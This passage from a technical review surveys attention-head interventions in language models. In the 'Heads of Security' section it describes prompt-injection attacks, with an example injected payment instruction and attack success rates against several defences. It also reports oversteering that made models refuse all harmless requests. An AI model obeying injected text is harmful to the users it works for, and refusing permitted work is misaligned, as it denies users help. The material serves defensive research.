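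The fixed image vector accounts for much of the method's benefit on some tasks. On a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture, LLaVA's accuracy was 75.1% without steering, 81.4% with the image vector alone and 81.7% with both vectors. In image captions, the truthfulness vector helped more. The share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 42.4% with the image vector alone, to 34.2% with the truthfulness vector alone and to 30.8% with both.

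### Choosing which head to switch off

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, adapt the choice of head instead of the direction. They had noticed that removing one head sometimes makes a model better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems from 63% to 79%. However, this was the best result from 48 heads and seven subjects, and the test has only 38 counting and probability problems, so the gain is six problems. Removing a different head, in the first layer, brought accuracy close to zero.

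Their method, SPRINT, tries to predict from the question which head to remove. The paper calls this pruning, but it is masking in the terms used here. The method has four steps:

1. Switch off each of 60 candidate heads in turn, and record which training problems the model then solves.
2. Give each head $j$ a trainable vector $v_j$. Turn each question $i$ into a vector $q_i$ with a sentence-embedding model and a trainable linear map.
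3. Train these so that each question lies close to the heads whose removal leads to a right answer.
4. For a new question, switch off the head with the closest vector for the whole answer.

If $\mathcal{M}_i^+$ is the set of heads whose removal gives a right answer to question $i$, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{M}_i^+}e^{-\lVert q_i-v_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert q_i-v_j\rVert^2}}\;-\;\lambda\sum_{j<k}s_{jk}\lVert v_j-v_k\rVert^2$$

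The fraction approaches 1 as the question moves towards the right heads and away from the others. If the model solves a question whichever head is removed, the fraction is already 1, so that question gives no information about which head to choose. In the second term, $s_{jk}$ is the share of questions on which removing $j$ gives the same result as removing $k$. This term pushes apart heads with similar results, so that the few heads closest to a question are less likely to be near-duplicates.

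SPRINT produces $N$ answers, each with a different one of the $N$ closest heads switched off. Nguyen and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the $N$ answers is right (Pass@N). They compare SPRINT with random sampling from the intact model at three temperatures (higher temperatures give more varied answers) and with switching off random heads from a group that did well on the training problems. SPRINT solved more problems than either method for nearly every $N$ on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, with the largest gains at four answers or fewer. The paper plots these gains without giving exact figures.

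The experiment never switches off the same head for every question, so it doesn't measure how much choosing a head for each question adds. It also doesn't test a fixed list of $N$ heads, which could do well on Pass@N. For example, if a model solves problems 1 to 60 out of 100 with head A off, and problems 41 to 100 with head B off, then switching off each head in turn solves all 100 within two answers per problem, without matching heads to problems. The closest control uses a random selection of good heads, but a developer would use the best heads from training.

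Decoding may also explain part of the gain at $N=1$. SPRINT always takes the most likely next token, while the intact model samples its tokens, with only slight randomness at the lowest temperature, 0.1. A fairer baseline would be the intact model with the same decoding as SPRINT.

All the methods produce the same number of answers per problem, but SPRINT needs much more preparation. Testing 60 heads on 1,500 training problems requires generating 90,000 solutions, while sampling from the intact model requires none. A fixed list of the best heads would need similar preparation but no trained matching rule. A practical system would also need a reliable checker to pick out a right answer, because Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the $N$ answers is right.

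Nguyen and colleagues tested SPRINT on only one model, which they chose because removing heads had helped it most on MATH-500, one of the two test sets. They acknowledge that they covered a narrow range of models and tasks.

### Testing whether the match matters

An adaptive method can beat a fixed one because it has better heads or directions to choose from, even if it matches them to inputs no better than chance. To test whether the matching helps, researchers could give each input the heads or direction that the method chose for another random input. This keeps the intervention strength and the overall mix of choices the same. If performance doesn't fall, the method isn't benefiting from the matching.

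In the two-group example, shuffling would give half the inputs the wrong push and leave an average distance of 4 units, the same as giving every input the average push. Correct matching would reduce the distance to zero. SPRINT's random-head baseline is similar to shuffling, but it doesn't use the mix of heads that SPRINT selects. The studies of IDEEA and vision-language models compare matched directions with fixed ones but not with shuffled ones.

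Matching the intervention to each input may add little in practice. In the earlier retrieval experiment, choosing new heads at each step had no consistent advantage over using a fixed list.

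## Can heads be made to treat different parts of the input differently?

Closing a head's gate blocks everything the head carries, whether it comes from a user's question or from the web page the question is about. A more precise intervention changes which tokens the head attends to, so that it blocks information from the web page but still carries information from the question. This requires a person or a system to mark which tokens belong to the question and which to the web page.

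### Attention steering towards marked text

Attention steering makes heads attend more to a marked part of the prompt, such as an instruction. An early version, PASTA (2023), multiplies the attention weights by fixed factors. Zeng and colleagues write the general rule as

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{m_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{k\le i} m_k\,\alpha_{ik}}$$

where the factor $m_j$ is larger for marked tokens than for the others. Adding $\log m_j$ to the raw scores before the softmax has the same effect. PASTA applies the rule only to selected heads. To find them, it steers each head in turn on a set of sample tasks, which takes many runs for every new model.

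A fixed factor takes no account of how much attention the marked text already gets. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, therefore let the factor vary. Their method, SpotLight, first measures the share of attention that the marked tokens $S$ receive:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

If this share is below a target $\psi^*$, SpotLight adds $\log(\psi^*/\psi_i)$ to the raw scores of the marked tokens. After the softmax, their new share is

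$$\frac{\psi^*}{1+\psi^*-\psi_i}$$

which is always slightly below the target. If the share already meets the target, nothing changes. With the target of 10% that Venkateswaran and Contractor used throughout, the two rules compare as follows:

| Attention on the instruction before steering | After a fixed factor of 5 | After SpotLight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 8% | 30.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 76.9% | 40% |

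The tests ran seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. SpotLight beat PASTA in all seven models. On HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, the average share of exactly correct answers was 50% without steering, 52% with PASTA and 55% with SpotLight. In that test, however, the marked text consisted of the facts needed for the answer, which a real user often wouldn't know.

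The clearest sign of oversteering came from a refusal test, in which the system prompt told the model to refuse requests about certain harmful topics. With PASTA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused even the harmless requests, every one of them. SpotLight improved refusals of harmful requests and, on average, left the answers to harmless ones intact. But raising its target made the models refuse more harmless requests too, so choosing a good target still matters when the strength is adaptive.

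SpotLight also steers every head in every layer, whereas PASTA steers a selected few, so broader coverage may explain part of the gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering all the heads of a single layer often gave worse results than no steering. Applying a fixed factor to every head would have separated the effect of coverage from that of adaptive steering, but Venkateswaran and Contractor don't report this test. SpotLight made responses 3% to 33% slower, depending on the model and the task.

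### Editing what a head carries from each token

The instruction-hierarchy method of Zeng and colleagues, called V-Steer, leaves alone the attention weights of the heads that direct logit attribution flags. It instead scales their value vectors, which hold what a head carries from each token:

$$x_j^{l-1}W_V^{l,h}\;\leftarrow\; m_j\,x_j^{l-1}W_V^{l,h}$$

By default, $m_j$ is 3.5 for tokens in the system message's instruction, 0.25 for tokens in the user's conflicting instruction and 1 for the rest. These values are fixed, but the heads and the marked tokens change with the prompt.

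Under V-Steer, the effective weights no longer have to sum to 1, which matters for heads that attend almost entirely to the user's instruction. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to the system's instruction, 85% to the user's and 10% to other text. V-Steer changes these to effective weights of 17.5%, 21.3% and 10%, so the head contributes about half as much as before. Attention steering with the same factors would rescale the weights to sum to 1, giving 36%, 44% and 21%, so the head would pass on about twice as much of the user's instruction as under V-Steer.

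Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with PASTA's rule for reweighting attention, tuned with the same effort but without PASTA's own selection of heads. On prompts where the user contradicts the system message, the model with reweighted attention followed the system message 58% to 79% of the time, less often than with V-Steer in every setting. Reweighting also made the model 2.4 times slower per token than the unmodified model. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, so changing them requires a slower method. V-Steer edits the stored value vectors once, before the answer begins, and adds about 1% to the time per token.

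On IHEval, a broader benchmark of conflicts between instructions, V-Steer combined with a prompt stating the hierarchy slightly beat a training-based method in three of four models. The combination was much weaker on safety, scoring 54.2% on the safety tests in Llama-3.1-8B, against 85.5% for the best trained model.

V-Steer's precision depends on which parts of the input are marked. The default version marks only the two conflicting instructions. A simpler version marks the whole system message and the whole user message, including the user's question. When Zeng and colleagues applied this version to MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. Suppressing the user's message less strongly, with a factor of 0.75, raised the score to 64.2%. With this setting, the model still obeyed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts, compared with 6.8% without steering.

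The intervention also lowers scores when the two messages agree. The average IHEval score on such prompts fell by only 2 points, but scores on two of the safety tests fell by about 8 points each. A trigger that detected real conflicts might avoid these losses.

### Heads of Security: three labels and a gate inside the softmax

Prompt injection is text in a document or tool output that is made to look like an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains the words "Send money to this account". The assistant should read those words as part of the page and not act on them.

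*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that gives every token one of three labels, called channels. The trusted channel contains the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output. The untrusted channel normally contains tool outputs, such as web pages and emails. The template channel contains the markers that chat software puts around each message. The software assigns the labels, so the model doesn't have to judge which sources to trust.

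Each head has a table of nine learned numbers, one for every combination of the current token's label and the label of the token it reads. If $s_{ij}$ is the head's raw attention score and $\kappa_i$ is the label of token $i$, the new attention weights are

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\sigma(g_{\kappa_i,\kappa_j})\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}\sigma(g_{\kappa_i,\kappa_k})\,e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The gate $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts before the weights are made to sum to 1. In this example, a trusted token reads three others:

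| | User's request | Injected instruction | Template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{s}$ | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Attention without gates | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Gate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gate times $e^{s}$ | 8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Attention with gates | 65% | 6% | 29% |

The head now gives the request ten times as much attention as the injected instruction, and its weights still sum to 1. Only the ratios between gates matter, so halving all three gates would change nothing. If every token had the same label, the gates would cancel out and Llama would behave exactly as before. Real chat prompts also contain template tokens, so Llama's behaviour could change slightly even when all the text is trusted.

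The gates for Llama-3.3-70B use nine learned numbers for each head, and the model has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the total is $80\times 64\times 9 = 46{,}080$. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, needed only 18,432. Shilov and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained only the gates. Each training example combined a user's instruction with an injected one in untrusted text, along with a good reply that followed the user and a bad reply that followed the injection. Training made the good reply more likely relative to the bad one.

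### How well the defence holds

The main comparison is with SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of examples and changes far more parameters (349 million for the 70B model). Shilov and colleagues tested both with automated attacks that adapt to a target model using only its responses. The table shows the highest success rate any of these attacks achieved on 100 new test cases.

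| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The 10% success rate may understate the risk, because a better-prepared attacker might do better. That rate came from an attack developed against SecAlign. The attack developed against Heads of Security itself succeeded only 3% of the time. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it rarely succeeded during development, so there was little to learn from.

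Heads of Security is much weaker against an attacker with full access to the model's weights. The attacker still succeeded in half the GPT-OSS-20B test cases, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model or SecAlign. For Llama-3.3-70B, the attack worked in 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 7 with Heads of Security and 6 with SecAlign, so the test doesn't show which defence is better. Anyone can download these models, so this kind of attack is realistic.

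On ordinary exam questions, Heads of Security did little damage. SecAlign did badly when the prompt began with worked examples:

| Test, with number of worked examples | Llama-3.3-70B | With SecAlign | With Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| MMLU, 5 | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 5 | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The SecAlign model often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. When Shilov and colleagues put each example in a separate turn of the conversation, the model's MMLU score recovered to 81.7%. More varied training data might therefore fix much of SecAlign's problem. The gates were trained on the same narrow data but avoided the problem, probably because they have too few parameters to fit as many accidental patterns.

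Performance drops more on tasks that require the model to use tools. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed when not under attack, and the second is the success rate of standard, non-adaptive attacks. The two versions of Heads of Security differ only in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the gates.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP (web browsing) |
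|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.3 / 23.8 | 58.3 / 38.2 | 56.2 / 10.2 |
| SecAlign, lowest learning rate | 60.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 22.0 | 61.1 / 7.4 |
| Heads of Security, lowest learning rate | 65.3 / 3.4 | 55.0 / 8.9 | 57.3 / 1.2 |
| Heads of Security, highest learning rate | 63.2 / 1.1 | 41.7 / 0.9 | 41.6 / 0.2 |

The version in the last row, which held adaptive attacks to 10%, completed about a quarter fewer tasks than the undefended model on AgentDyn and WASP. The gentler version kept nearly all the model's usefulness and still blocked most standard attacks. Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate on AgentDyn also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%. With SecAlign it rose to 41.7%.

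### Different gates for different heads

A simpler defence would make every head pay less attention to untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with one constant gate for all heads. When they cut the weight of untrusted tokens to about a quarter, relative to trusted ones, 11.1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and the model completed 60.8% of tasks under attack. Cutting the weight to about a tenth reduced attack success to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of tasks. With the strongest learned gates, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6% of tasks.

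The learned gates do better than the uniform gate because they can block some heads from reading untrusted text while others continue to process it. But the uniform gate wasn't trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much it matters which head gets which gates. Shuffling the learned gates among the heads would test that directly.

Most of the learned gates reduce a head's attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the attention-increasing gates help the model notice injected instructions. They tested this by asking GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injections. The undefended model flagged 11.0% of them. It flagged 28.2% with only the attention-increasing gates active, 3.6% with only the attention-reducing gates active, and 3.1% with all gates active. The full defence therefore makes the model less likely to warn a user about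 an attack, although the attack is also less likely to work.

### Fixed gates with a changing effect

Heads of Security falls between a static and an adaptive intervention. It uses the same heads, timing and gate values for every input, but the tokens each gate affects depend on the labels that come with the input. The gates don't respond to the content of the text, so a recipe and a malicious command on the same web page are treated the same.

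In the Canberra example, suppose the sentence about the cousin comes from an untrusted web page in input A and from the user in input B. A fixed gate that uses the labels to stop the copy head from reading untrusted text then gets both inputs right. If the user wrote both sentences, the labels are identical, so no setting of the gates gets both right.

Labels could separate a user's opinion from a passage in a textbook. In principle, a gate could then reduce the influence of the opinion without weakening that of the textbook, which the pruning experiments of Shapira and colleagues did not achieve. Labels can't fully remedy sycophancy, though, because they can't separate a user's valid corrections from mistaken ones, since both come from the user.

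Labelling by source also assumes that a source is either safe to obey or not. A user who asks an assistant to install a program may want it to follow the instructions on the program's web page. Someone would have to mark that page as trusted, and any instruction injected into it would then be trusted too.

### Gates trained into the model

The gates that some models learn during their original training are part of their architecture, not a method of controlling behaviour, but they can do something that a constant gate cannot.

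The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful. Many heads then put much of their attention on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first in the text. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, the idea that sinks let a head do nothing dates to 2019 work on BERT, in which many heads attended almost entirely to a separator token.

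Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether gates make sinks unnecessary. They trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with a different kind of gate on its heads' outputs. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some token in the first half of a text.

| Gate | Share of sink heads |
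|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| One per head, depends on the current token's representation | 6.4% |
| One shared by all heads, depends on the current token's representation | 31.2% |
| One per head, constant | 41.3% |
| Depends only on the token's position | 41.1% |

Input-dependent gates for each head nearly eliminated attention sinks, while constant gates left most of them in place. A constant gate can only reduce a head's output by the same factor at every token, so the model still needs a sink to suppress the head at just the tokens where its output isn't useful. A gate shared by all heads can't suppress one head and leave the others on. All these models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 10.0 to 10.2.

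*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* found much the same in 2025. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), giving each head its own input-dependent gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate shared across heads left it at 30.1%.

Another design gives each head an artificial sink, a learned number $b$ that takes up attention but carries no information. GPT-OSS-20B has one in every head. With $Z_i=\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}$ as the sum over real tokens, the attention weights become

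$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i+e^{b}}=\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{b}}\,\alpha_{ij}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) points out that the fraction in front of $\alpha_{ij}$ is a gate. The gate varies with the input even though $b$ is fixed. With $e^b=1$, the gate is 0.9 for a head with strong matches, say $Z_i=9$, and 0.2 for a head with only weak matches, say $Z_i=0.25$.

*Step 3.5 Flash* uses a gate, $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$, that is equivalent to replacing the fixed sink term $e^b$ with $e^{-w^\top x_i}Z_i$, so the size of the sink depends on the current token. In a 100-billion-parameter test model, this gate scored higher than the fixed sink on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and raised the average from 62.5 to 64.4.
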